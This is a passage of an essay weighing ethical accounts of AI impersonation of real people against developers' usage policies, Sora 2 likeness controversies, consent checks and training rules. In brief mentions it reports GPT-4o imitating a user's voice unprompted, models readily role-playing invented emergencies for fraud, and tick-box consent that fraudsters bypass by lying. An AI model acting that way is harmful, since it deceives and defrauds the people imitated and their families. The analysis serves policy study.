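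The journalist James Vlahos avoided much of this problem with his "Dadbot". He recorded about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father, a willing participant, and built the chatbot mainly from those words. The chatbot sometimes had no good answer. The daughter has less material, but her chatbot could quote the letters where possible, identify which letter it is quoting, and say when it is guessing. This would make it a better record of her father, though a less convincing imitation.

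Her brother shouldn't have a veto over what she does alone with letters their father wrote to her. But she shouldn't play him the voice at Christmas without warning, or let it discuss what he told their father in confidence. If she wants it to give a speech at a wedding, the family should decide together, and someone should introduce the words as hers.

Suppose she later finds a note from her father asking that nobody build a machine to imitate him. She might reasonably doubt that a dead man can be wronged, and the chatbot may be helping her. But she now knows what he wanted, the one thing she had been guessing at, so she should delete the chatbot and keep the letters.

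## What AI developers' rules say about impersonation

The daughter needs a company's software to build her chatbot, and that company will usually have rules about imitating real people. Some of these rules are in a usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with the product, and the company can ban anyone who breaks them. Other rules describe how the model should respond, and the developer trains the model to follow them. Companies rarely explain in either kind of document why imitating someone is wrong. But the conditions they set show which account of the wrong they rely on, and it often differs from the one their headings suggest.

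### Who imitates whom

*Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) surveys platforms that let people simulate particular individuals. It distinguishes the operator who uses the platform, the target whose features it reproduces, and the audience for the result. In the Emergency Call, the fraudster is the operator, the daughter is the target and the parent is the audience. One person can also have more than one role. The man in the Restored Voice is both operator and target, and the user of Ruth's chatbot is both operator and audience. The target can also be the audience, as when an abuser posts altered videos of a party to make his victim doubt her memory.

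A target can also be a fictional character or a studio. Bukingolts calls these proxy figures, because imitating them means imitating the people who made them. Cloning a cartoon character's voice copies the voice actor, and adding the character's looks and lines copies its artists and writers too.

The survey sorts the platforms into ten types by input and output, such as text to speech, and gives an example of each. One example is a paragraph for a novel in Virginia Woolf's style, and another is a documentary narrated in a celebrity's cloned voice. None of the ten is a fraud, and six imitate only a style. A ban on all imitation would therefore stop many uses that few people object to, so companies have to specify which imitations they prohibit.

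### The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, address impersonation twice. Under privacy, they forbid using people's likeness, including their voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A separate list bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

The likeness clause applies only if the person didn't agree and people might think the result is real. If the snack company in the Advert labelled the singer's voice as AI-made, it could argue that nobody would mistake the advert for a real recording, even though listeners might still think she had approved it. Despite its heading, the clause relies mainly on the deception account, and it doesn't clearly cover deception about whether the person approved. The singer's consent would exempt the advert from this clause but not from the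 ban on deceit, which could still apply to a fake "live" album she had approved.

OpenAI doesn't define "impersonation" in the other list. Taken literally, the word might cover the Minister's Speech. But the other items are mostly ways of cheating people, so the company probably means imitation meant to fool people.

Anthropic is more explicit. Its current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document. Under the heading of disinformation, Anthropic forbids users to impersonate real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". It exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, so the Minister's Speech is acceptable as long as the joke is clear.

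This clause doesn't mention consent. Whether it forbids an imitation of the singer depends on whether the imitation misleads anyone, not on whether she agreed to it, which is almost exactly the deception account. Ruth's chatbot doesn't break this clause, because its only user knows what it is. Anthropic also forbids large-scale automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin. This would apply to calls like the ones Eric Adams sent in languages he couldn't speak, even though the voice was his own.

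ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes an April 2026 version of the policy, in which Anthropic put its ban on passing off AI as human next to clauses on health records and biometric data. The ban would fit better under disinformation, because someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person has been deceived but has not had their privacy invaded.

Other clauses cover some of what a rule against deception misses. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to shame, humiliate or bully anyone. The patient in the Labelled Insult would break this rule if he asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to write the script for Marta's clip, no matter how clearly he labelled the result. OpenAI also bans harassment, and both companies ban intimate images of people who haven't agreed to them. These rules at least partly fit the dignity account.

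Both companies also forbid users from infringing intellectual property, so their rules reflect the property account wherever the law treats a voice as property. Anthropic also requires users to obey the laws of their own jurisdiction. The same voice clone could therefore break Anthropic's policy in Tennessee, where the ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their voices, but not in a place without such a law.

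OpenAI's privacy rules probably don't protect Ruth. They forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by aggregating their private information without authorisation. This could cover a chatbot made from ten years of her messages, but a reading that broad might also stop the user from asking for a summary of an old group chat, which OpenAI is very unlikely to intend.

### How OpenAI wants its models to behave

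OpenAI publishes a separate document, the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). It has included rules about respecting creators and protecting people's privacy since the first version in 2024. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025) goes through the February 2025 version rule by rule.

The examples for the rule on creators were requests for a song's lyrics and a paywalled article. Both involve copying works, so they give the model no reason to decline the Novelist's Manner. Under the privacy rule, the model should decline requests for private information about people, even if it is available online. But the model may transform sensitive personal data that the user supplied, and the user of Ruth's chatbot supplies all her messages.

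OpenAI's rules also prohibited lying, but that rule concerned what the model tells its user. In the Emergency Call, the user is the fraudster, who knows the truth, and the parent is the person deceived. A model that followed OpenAI's rules would refuse to help the fraudster because he is committing a crime, not because it would be lying to him.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarises four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, but lists no changes about impersonation. A section OpenAI added in October 2025 could still affect the Private Companion and the Father's Voice, because it discourages responses that might isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the system. None of the four accounts covers these harms to users. They are concerned with the person copied and with people who might be deceived.

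### Consent, ownership and style

Companies that sell likenesses tend to give consent more weight. Luma AI's *Content Policy*, which covers a video generator, forbids realistic likenesses of real people who haven't agreed to them, and singles out those meant to deceive people or to hurt the person shown. A likeness can break the rule without deceiving anyone, though deception makes the violation worse. If the patient had clearly labelled Marta's replica and made it read out the surgery's opening hours, he would still have broken Luma's rule and, on the autonomy account, wronged her.

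The difference from Anthropic makes sense because Claude mostly writes, and strictly requiring consent for writing would stop people from drafting satire, history or fiction about anyone who hadn't agreed to it. Realistic video of a person is a narrower category, so requiring consent for it forbids less.

Before OpenAI clones a voice from a recording, it requires the speaker to read out a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice" and permits the company to make a synthetic model of it. The sentence uses the language of property, but the speaker is giving permission, not selling anything. OpenAI would presumably want that permission even from someone whose voice had no market value.

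| Rule | Heading or reason | Account it mainly relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: no likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | Privacy | Deception, with consent as an excuse |
| Anthropic: no misleading impersonation | Disinformation | Deception |
| Anthropic: no shaming or humiliating people | Cruelty and psychological harm | Dignity |
| Luma AI: no realistic likeness without consent | Consent | Autonomy |
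| OpenAI: no voice clone without the speaker's statement | Consent of the voice's "owner" | Autonomy, in the language of property |

Adobe has the strictest rule on style. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) forbids the names of artists and real known people in prompts for AI-generated content, along with phrases such as "in the style of". The rule covers the prompt, so it applies even if the picture looks nothing like the artist's work. The same rule applied to fiction would forbid the Novelist's Manner.

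That fits a strong version of the property account, on which artists own their styles, but Adobe needn't hold that view. A business that licenses pictures to other businesses has good reason to avoid arguments about whose style a picture resembles, and it is much easier to check for a name than for a resemblance.

### Where a rule can act

A company can train its model to decline a request, restrict what the product can do, check the output, verify consent, label the output or remove it after a complaint. These safeguards fail in different ways, so a rule's weaknesses depend on which safeguards it relies on.

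Training is the most flexible method, because a model can consider the whole conversation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

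The test shows little about how models handle impersonation. It averages fewer than three conversations for each part of the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe report no separate figure for imitating people. The conversations were text-only, and the users in them were not trying to trick the model. Ren's experiment with requests to use a face is more direct evidence. The systems Ren tested did much better when their instructions stated that they needed valid permission, which suggests that developers should include this requirement.

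Even a well-trained model knows only what appears in the conversation. It can't ring Ruth to ask whether she minds.

Restricting a product to certain voices avoids this problem, because the system doesn't need to check who is asking for another one. OpenAI's *Text to speech* describes a service with 13 built-in voices. It also lists "impressions" among the things a user can ask for, so restricting the voice doesn't stop the system from imitating someone's manner. A built-in voice can also remind people of somebody, as Sky did.

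OpenAI also lets customers create a voice by describing qualities such as pitch and accent, but they may not ask for an imitation of a named person or a fictional character. No one has to record their consent, since the voice isn't meant to be anyone's. The company warns that such a voice may not be unique. It could also happen to sound like a real person.

A system can also imitate someone without being asked. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* recounts that while OpenAI was testing GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, the model once shouted "No!" and then continued in an imitation of the user's voice. Background noise seems to have triggered it. Training a model to decline requests can't prevent unrequested imitation like this.

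OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to use only voices the company had selected, trained it to match a sample of the permitted voice, and ran a separate classifier to detect any other voice in the output. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the permitted voice. About 4% of its alarms were false in English conversations, and about 5% in other languages. This is an impressive result, but the classifier only has to recognise that a voice isn't one of a few permitted ones, which is much easier than recognising whose voice it is.

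Checking consent is harder, because the person whose consent is needed may not be the company's customer. For a clone made from a recording, OpenAI asks for one recording of the consent statement and another of the voice to copy. It rejects the request if the speakers don't match or if the speaker departs from the script. The fraudster in the Emergency Call may have a holiday video of the daughter, but it is unlikely to show her reading the consent statement. OpenAI also limits the service to customers it has approved.

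In 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone voices from publicly available recordings using six companies' products. It succeeded easily with four, which had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed. The test was small, and the companies may have improved since.

The stricter check also excludes both the man in the Restored Voice and the daughter in the Father's Voice, because it depends on speech. On the autonomy account, their cases are quite different, because the man wants the clone and nobody knows what the father would have wanted. The check also establishes only that the speaker agreed to a synthetic model of the voice. A separate agreement would have to cover what the model may say.

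Labeling is the last step, after the copy has been made. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, every video from Sora, the company's video generator, had visible and invisible signs of its origin, including metadata in C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Many videos also had a moving watermark with the creator's name. OpenAI also kept image and audio search tools to trace videos back to Sora.

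Unlike the labels the law requires, the watermark shows who made the video. It doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

### Complaints about Sora 2

Removal after a complaint puts the burden on the person copied, who first has to find the copy. To help, YouTube has extended a tool that detects people's likenesses to all creators in its partner programme, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. Creators can ask YouTube to review and remove videos that use their likeness without permission. The tool is useful to people with an audience to protect, but it can't help Ruth, because her copy is on somebody else's laptop.

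Complaints can also change the rules. In autumn 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates videos from written prompts, and users soon made videos of famous people, living and dead. SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025) reported that users made videos of Robin Williams despite the ban he had left, and that his daughter Zelda called them "disgusting" and "not what he'd want". After Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice wrote "Please stop" on social media, OpenAI also had to pause videos of him.

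Sora 2 could also reproduce the actor Bryan Cranston, who complained to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025, OpenAI announced stronger protections. Cranston thanked the company and said he had been concerned for "all performers whose work and identity can be misused in this way". But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained exactly what it was changing.

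OpenAI maintained that its policy had required living people to opt in from the start. If so, enforcement failed in Cranston's case, and a better-written rule wouldn't have helped him. The company did change what it allowed for depictions of the dead. It still thought there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but it accepted that their estates should have a say.

None of these objections was mainly about deception. Zelda Williams knew that her father hadn't made the videos, and so did most of the people who sent them to her. She complained that they were disgusting, which concerns dignity, and that he wouldn't have wanted them, which concerns autonomy, so a larger watermark wouldn't have addressed either complaint.

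Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had stopped blocking requests for still images of well-known people and begun to allow them unless the person opted out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a member of the company defended giving users more freedom and then revising policies in response to feedback, which "isn't failure". That is reasonable when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. With likenesses, though, the feedback comes from people whom users have already copied, and probably mostly from those who can make themselves heard.

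In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) studied who is at risk from synthetic voices, using 569 recorded incidents, reports from 1,067 people in the United States, and 2,221 Reddit discussions. They argue that celebrities may get help from courts and platforms, while voice actors, influencers and ordinary people often have less protection. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose people whose voices are useful to them and who can't do much about it.

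Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that by March 2026 Sora's users could make videos from photographs of other people if they declared that those people had consented. OpenAI presented this as a way to make videos of family and friends. Cranston had a union to take up his complaint, but someone like Ruth would have depended on the user telling the truth about having asked her.

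## Testing each account as a rule for training

When a Sora user declared that a relative had agreed to appear in a video, the system had to rely on that statement. An account can therefore be right about why imitation wrongs people and still make a poor rule for training, because applying it depends on facts unavailable to the model.

### Four rules

Each account suggests an instruction that a developer could write down:

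- Property: decline to exploit a marketable identity, or to replace the work its owner sells, unless the owner has licensed the use.
- Dignity: decline to produce content that degrades an identifiable person or uses them as a prop.
- Autonomy: decline to speak as an identifiable person without that person's permission.
- Deception: decline if the result is likely to mislead someone about who made it or who approved it. Otherwise grant the request with a label.

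Every imitation uses someone for something, so "prop" is best limited to using a person as an object of contempt or gratification. Speaking as someone means answering or performing in the first person as them, so a story in a novelist's manner doesn't count.

Developers can turn a written rule into behaviour fairly directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. A model is first given the relevant policy and answers prompts while reasoning about how the policy applies. The developers discard the unsafe answers and train the new model on the rest without showing it the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rule from memory. Then, in reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well each answer complies with the policy, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the product of the two scores,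 so an imitation that clearly breaks the rule gets no reward, however good it is. An answer that declines but offers a useful alternative can still get a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on crime, sexual content, hate and private information, but not on impersonation. A developer could presumably add a policy on imitation, but both graders receive only the user's prompt and the model's final answer. If neither the prompt nor the answer shows whether Ruth agreed to a chatbot of her, the reward can't depend on whether she did.

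A good rule for training should therefore depend on something the model can observe. It should also lead to the right decisions, avoid harmful refusals, and still work when users lie or when the model applies a single policy to millions of requests.

### Verdicts on the eight cases

The table shows what a hypothetical model that knew all the facts would do under each rule. A real model would also have rules against fraud and harassment, so "Grant" means only that the rule being tested gives no reason to decline.

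| Case | Property | Dignity | Autonomy | Deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Advert | Decline | Grant | Decline | Decline |
| The Emergency Call | Grant | Grant | Decline | Decline |
| The Private Companion | Grant | Grant | Decline | Grant with a label |
| The Labelled Insult | Grant | Decline | Decline | Grant with a label |
| The Novelist's Manner | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant with a label |
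| The Minister's Speech | Grant | Grant | Decline | Grant with a label |
| The Father's Voice | Grant | Grant | Decline | Grant with a label |
| The Restored Voice | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant with a label |

The property rule would allow the Emergency Call because the daughter's voice has no market, and the dignity rule would allow it because a plea for help doesn't degrade her. Someone could stretch "prop" to cover the daughter, but the real objection to the call is that it deceives her parent. The dignity rule would also allow the Advert, since the clone may sing beautifully. The property and deception rules would both allow the Labelled Insult, in which Marta's own face and voice call her repulsive.

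A system trained on the autonomy rule declines all three of these, but it also declines the Minister's Speech, which would give ministers a veto over jokes about them. In the Father's Voice, the rule requires permission that nobody can give. In the Private Companion, the system declines because of what is at most a small wrong.

The deception and dignity rules together get all eight cases roughly right, because each covers cases the other misses. The label is a nuisance in the Restored Voice, where a man would have to announce that his voice is artificial before making an everyday request. But the eight cases don't show that a developer can do without the autonomy rule, because none of them involves an open, harmless imitation of someone who is known to object. If the user mentions that Ruth once said she would hate to have a chatbot made of her, only the autonomy rule gives the model a reason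 to decline, since nobody will be misled and the chatbot will portray her kindly.

### What a model can observe

The dignity rule does best here. The model writes Marta's lines itself, so it can tell that they are degrading no matter what the patient says they are for. He could get around this by asking for a clip in which she says "I know what I am" and adding the insult in a caption. That takes more effort than lying, and the clip is weaker without the caption.

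Under the property rule, a model can often recognise a famous name, but it can't check whether the user has a licence, and a company selling crisps doesn't have to tell it that the request is commercial. Under the autonomy rule, the model can usually tell when a user wants it to impersonate a particular person, but not whether that person agreed.

Whether an output deceives anyone depends on how it is used. "Mum, it's me, I've lost my phone and I need £400" could be a line in a novel, an example in a bank's fraud-awareness class, or the start of a fraud. In early 2025, Shi and colleagues found that all the models they tested readily agreed to impersonate people deceptively, including by inventing emergencies to get money. Those models are old, and a developer can train newer ones to decline when the user announces a fraud, but it is harder to train them to handle a user who doesn't announce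 it.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of models judging intentions badly. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. It answered in full when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but declined when the request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". To address this, they trained models to judge whether the answer is safe rather than guess the user's purpose. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers from a model trained this way as safe, compared with 87% for a similar model trained on refusals. The reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

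Judging a request by the answer it would produce works less well for imitation. Detailed instructions for a bomb are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but a message to a mother in her daughter's voice is harmless or criminal depending on who sends it. A model can still leave out details that only a fraudster needs, such as the daughter's real name, her pet name for her mother, or the hotel where she is staying this week. If a novelist asks for such a scene, the model can write it about an invented family, which meets her request and is of little use to a fraudster.

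### What wrong refusals cost

Safety training can make a model decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model trained to be wary of imitation might decline to write Napoleon's lines for a school play, or to keep Ruth's tone when translating her letter.

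Developers can reduce this problem without simply making models more permissive. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes a method that adjusts how a model chooses its next words, without further training. Across five benchmarks, it cut the refusal rate for harmless requests by an average of 10.35% and slightly raised the rate for malicious ones. The paper did not test imitation, where harmless and malicious requests can be identical, so the gains there may be smaller.

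The harm a refusal does also depends on what the model offers instead. *PsychoSafe* (2026) treats a refusal as a social interaction in which the user's feelings and autonomy are at stake. Prompts based on this idea improved the quality of refusals by 28% over a generic baseline, though models trained on it did less well on unfamiliar kinds of request. If a model won't speak as the dead father, it could offer to find what he wrote about his daughter's childhood, which is much better than a curt apology. No such offer would help the man in the Restored Voice, because he needs to speak.

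Suppose that a wrongful use does 100 units of harm and declining a good use does 1 (all the numbers here are invented). Let p be the chance that a request is a misuse. The expected harm is 100p from granting the request and 1 − p from declining it. Declining does less expected harm when 100p > 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. If 2% of requests are misuses, the model should decline them all, even though 98% are legitimate.

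Now suppose we add a consent check that passes 5% of misuses and 90% of honest requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 200 are misuses and 9,800 are honest. The check passes 10 of the misuses and 8,820 of the honest requests, so about 0.1% of the requests that pass (10/8,830) are misuses. That is well below 1%, so the model should grant requests that pass the check.

| Policy for 10,000 requests | Misuses granted | Honest requests declined | Total cost |
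| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant everything | 200 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Grant only what passes the check | 10 | 980 | 1,980 |

The check could pass up to 44% of misusers before declining every request became the better policy. But asking users to tick a box saying they have permission would pass nearly all misusers, because a fraudster will tick it. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish text-to-speech system, admits that for its instant voice clones "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". For professional clones, the speaker must also read something aloud live, and the developers check that the voices match.

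The accounts differ on what counts as misuse and how serious each misuse is. Suppose there are 10,000 requests for a chatbot of a private acquaintance, with no consent check. Of the users, 200 plan to fool somebody with the chatbot, 20 want to humiliate the person, 9,000 haven't asked the person's permission, and nobody is selling anything. Each row below includes only what is wrong under that account.

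| Account | Misuses | Cost of each | Decline if misuse exceeds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property | 0 | – | – | Grant |
| Dignity | 20 (0.2%) | 100 | 1% | Grant |
| Deception | 200 (2%) | 100 | 1% | Decline |
| Autonomy, if copying without permission costs as much as a wrong refusal | 9,000 (90%) | 1 | 50% | Decline |
| Autonomy, if it costs a tenth as much | 9,000 (90%) | 0.1 | 91% | Grant |

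The dignity verdict is less lax than it looks, since the model can decline the 20 individually when they ask for something humiliating. The autonomy verdict depends on how bad a bare wronging is, which philosophers disagree about. Someone who denies that it is a wrong at all would give it no weight and always grant the request.

A defender of autonomy may also object to the arithmetic. If fifty strangers would each enjoy an hour in your kitchen while you are out, their enjoyment doesn't add up to permission. The objection is right when the model has information that the person has refused. Without that information, either imitating the person or declining could be a mistake, and the calculation is a reasonable way to choose.

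### One policy for millions of requests

A model that misjudges a type of request repeats the mistake every time someone makes that request, whereas a human impressionist who misjudges a request makes one mistake. At a million requests, the consent check in the example would still let through 1,000 misusers. The check would also become less effective once somebody posted a way round it online, because the same trick would work for everyone. A developer therefore can't rely on a single measurement of the pass rate.

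The dignity rule is hard to apply because people disagree about what is degrading. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports interviews in which women described deepfakes as inherently dangerous. It found that women were more likely to be blamed and socially sanctioned for a deepfake, even when people knew it was fake. A clip of a woman dancing at a party might be unremarkable in one country and ruin her in another, and a model can't predict where the clip will end up. She has a much better idea, and she will suffer if the judgement is wrong, so there is good reason to leave it to her, as the autonomy rule does.

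But requiring permission also does more damage at scale. If a model used by a billion people declines to mock a minister, a whole kind of joke becomes harder to make, whereas if one comedian declines, other comedians will do it.

The property account has the opposite problem, because each request looks harmless on its own. One video narrated in an actor's voice does her almost no harm, but a million may put her out of work. A model has access only to the current conversation, so it can't detect when the combined harm becomes serious. As with imitations of style, paying performers would address this better than a rule about when to decline.

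### One rule or several

Users can predict a single rule, testers can check it, and the developer can explain it in a sentence. Exceptions let people get around the rule by lying, for example by claiming that a clip is satire. Every extra judgement is also another chance for error. A model that gets each of three independent judgements right 95% of the time gets all three right only about 86% of the time.

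The deception account would be the best single rule for a developer to apply to every product. It stops the most damaging frauds, allows satire and fiction, and protects audiences as well as the people copied. But a developer who trained a model on it alone would have to accept the Labelled Insult. The autonomy account would be the safest for the people copied, but it would mean giving up the Minister's Speech. The property account is too narrow to be the only rule, though it protects performers from losing work to their own clones. The dignity account is the easiest to apply from inside a conversation, but it misses nearly every flattering fake.

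The obvious alternative is to combine them. Autonomy would set the default, deception and dignity would determine how serious a violation is, and the value of free expression would supply exceptions. A model could apply this in steps:

1. If the request doesn't involve speaking as an identifiable person or copying their voice or appearance, the rule doesn't apply. The Novelist's Manner stops here.
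2. If it does, look for evidence that the person agreed to this use. The more the use could deceive people or degrade the person, the stronger the evidence has to be.
3. If the evidence isn't good enough, decline unless an exception applies, such as satire of public figures, history, evident fiction, or a relative's private memorial.
4. Even with permission or an exception, decline if the result would probably mislead people about something that matters to them.

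If a misuse would do 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use would do good, the model should decline when the chance of misuse is above about 1%. If the harm and the good are equal, the chance can be as high as 50%. A tick-box might therefore be enough for a birthday greeting but nowhere near enough for a telephone call asking for money.

Permission comes first because only the person copied can give it, and deception has its own step because the audience's complaint doesn't depend on that permission. Degradation doesn't need a separate step, since the person's consent usually removes the complaint. Combining the rules also lets a model handle both the Labelled Insult and the Minister's Speech correctly, which neither deception nor autonomy can do alone, and that seems worth some extra mistakes. A critic could still call this a list of intuitions in a convenient order, and that is partly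 true, particularly of the exceptions, which will always leave out someone with a good reason.

*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar framework based on harm and proportionality, supported by values such as permission and transparency. The weight of these values varies between fields such as medicine, education and entertainment. A developer who used the framework for training would still have to specify the weights.

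### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to favour permission as the default for voices and faces. In an August 2025 Ipsos survey, 84% agreed that people should be protected from unauthorised AI replicas of their voice and likeness, according to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025). The same share wanted labels on AI-generated posts. Fewer, 75%, agreed that people should have a right to license their voice and likeness for AI training. One of the researchers concluded that people prefer protection from harm to ownership. That may be true, but the questions also differed in subject, since one was about replicas and the other about training. People also agree more easily with a statement when they don't hear the arguments against it.

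In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 59% of 1,082 American adults said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to make realistic images of public figures, and 21% said they should. The question didn't mention permission, labels or satire, so we can't tell which account the 59% had in mind. The survey also found that 55% thought it unacceptable for film-makers to re-create dead actors, but only 41% objected to making an actor look younger, perhaps because people assumed the actor had agreed to it.

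Smaller studies suggest that people's views depend on the circumstances. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports that interviewees judged chatbots of the dead by when people used them, for whom and on what conditions, rather than as good or bad in themselves. In ADM+S's *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (2026), a pilot survey of a non-representative sample of 61 people, many said they had felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised a voice was artificial. One participant thought a human should express anything worth expressing, but made an exception for "a prosthetic for someone who can't speak", as in the Restored Voice case.

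None of these polls covered copying a writer's manner or making a private chatbot of a friend, the cases on which the accounts disagree most. Polls can't settle who is wronged, because a majority can be mistaken. But they do show what people are likely to assume when they let someone record them, and a company that departs from those assumptions should at least tell people beforehand.

### Text, voice and video

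The default should be most relaxed for text. People write about one another constantly, and a model that needed permission to write in anyone's voice would be useless for history, fiction and journalism. In text, a model can also talk about Ruth instead of as her, which a voice clone can't do. "Ruth would probably be hurt, but I'm guessing" gives a user rehearsing an apology most of what they need without attributing the guess to her. It's also more honest, because the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested often got people's opinions wrong. A model could speak as a private person for a short rehearsal, but ask for that person's agreement before taking on their persona as a permanent companion. If the user says that the person has refused, it should decline.

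For voice, permission should be the firm default. Few good uses of a realistic clone need the voice of someone who hasn't agreed, and a company can check consent before it makes the clone. Companies can't yet replace this check with software that catches unauthorised clones later, because such software isn't good at telling whose voice a clone copies. Kato (2026) tested this in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, using recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. The software represents each voice as a list of numbers and identifies an actor if the numbers for a suspect recording are close enough to hers.

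With a general-purpose model trained on English speech, the software wrongly matched about half the clones of people outside the register to an innocent actor. At the same setting, it missed 32% of the clones that one cloning system had made of actors in the register. A stricter setting would reduce false accusations but miss more clones of registered actors. A model trained on Japanese voice actors reduced false accusations to between 1.5% and 10%, still too many for automatic punishment. Kato recommends allowing the software to return no match and sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

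Voice actors are an unusually hard test for a training rule because they have trained voices and perform in many styles. They are also the people who most need its protection.

Video falls between text and voice. Political satirists have a stronger claim to use someone's face than advertisers do, but a clip can lose its label in seconds. A model could allow a minister's likeness when the satire is obvious from the picture, such as a cartoon or a minister arguing with a talking pothole, and require permission for realistic footage of a plausible event. This rule would block some good satire, though satirists could still make it with an actor, as they did before. For private people, the model should require permission for any realistic video. It can usually recognise an attempt to degrade someone from the scene described in the request.

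### Who owes what to whom

The user often knows facts that the model can't see, so a user who lies about them bears most of the responsibility. If a user wants a chatbot of Ruth, only the user can easily ask her. Users also decide where the output goes, so they should leave its label on and correct anyone who takes it for real.

The company that deploys the model, such as a memorial service or an audiobook publisher, knows what its product is for. It can verify a narrator's identity, keep a record of what she allowed, and give her someone to complain to. It should also control what users can share outside its service. Bukingolts notes that some platforms let users share the voice model as well as recordings made with it. Someone who downloads the model can make the voice say anything, so permission to produce one recording shouldn't include permission to share the model.

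The developer trains the default behaviour that every deploying company inherits. It should choose a default that is safe even when a company checks nothing, and let companies that verify consent relax it. A speech therapist's service, for example, shouldn't have to work around a refusal for every patient. Only the developer can also test the rule across many products and notice when a new way around it spreads between them. The developer can do little about someone who fine-tunes an open model.

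A user who lies about having consent takes on much of the blame, but the lie doesn't always clear the company. If a fraudster forges a convincing consent recording, the company may have done everything reasonable. The company hasn't done enough if it only asked him to tick a box. A developer that sells voice cloning to companies it knows are careless also shares the blame.

### Does training wrong anyone before there is any output?

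A model may learn a person's manner long before any user asks for it. On the deception account, this learning can't wrong the person, because nobody has yet been deceived. The dignity account also gives little reason to object, unless merely using someone's words as material degrades that person. If it did, linguists would degrade every author whose sentences they studied.

The property account gives a better reason to object if the developer copied her books without a licence, but that objection is about the books, not her manner. Rothman says it is an open question whether training on people's identities infringes their publicity rights. The 75% who wanted a right to license their voice for training presumably think it should count as infringement.

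Whether training violates autonomy depends largely on what the developer has built. On Kirkpatrick's view, making a picture public doesn't give others permission to use it as raw material for new performances. A general model that has read a million authors has learned how people write, but it hasn't yet produced a performance by any of them. A voice clone of Marta, or a model fine-tuned on Ruth's messages, is made to imitate one particular person. It is like a key that a stranger has cut to your house, which you could reasonably ask him to hand over before he used it.

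Permission to record someone's voice doesn't include permission to clone it. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a research project, cloned voices from existing speech collections whose licences allowed research on the recordings. The researchers accept that this permission isn't necessarily consent "to generate novel utterances in an individual's voice". They hadn't asked the speakers, so they limited the synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research and required anyone requesting it to identify themselves. These limits reduce the risk to the speakers, but it would have been better to ask them.

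A developer therefore doesn't need a novelist's permission for its model to learn what her prose is like, although it may need a licence to copy her books. But it should get a person's permission before it builds a system specifically to speak as them. In an intermediate case, a general model might learn a celebrity's voice so well that users can reproduce it just by typing the celebrity's name, even though nobody intended this. Once the developer finds out, it should stop the model from producing the voice on request unless the celebrity agrees.
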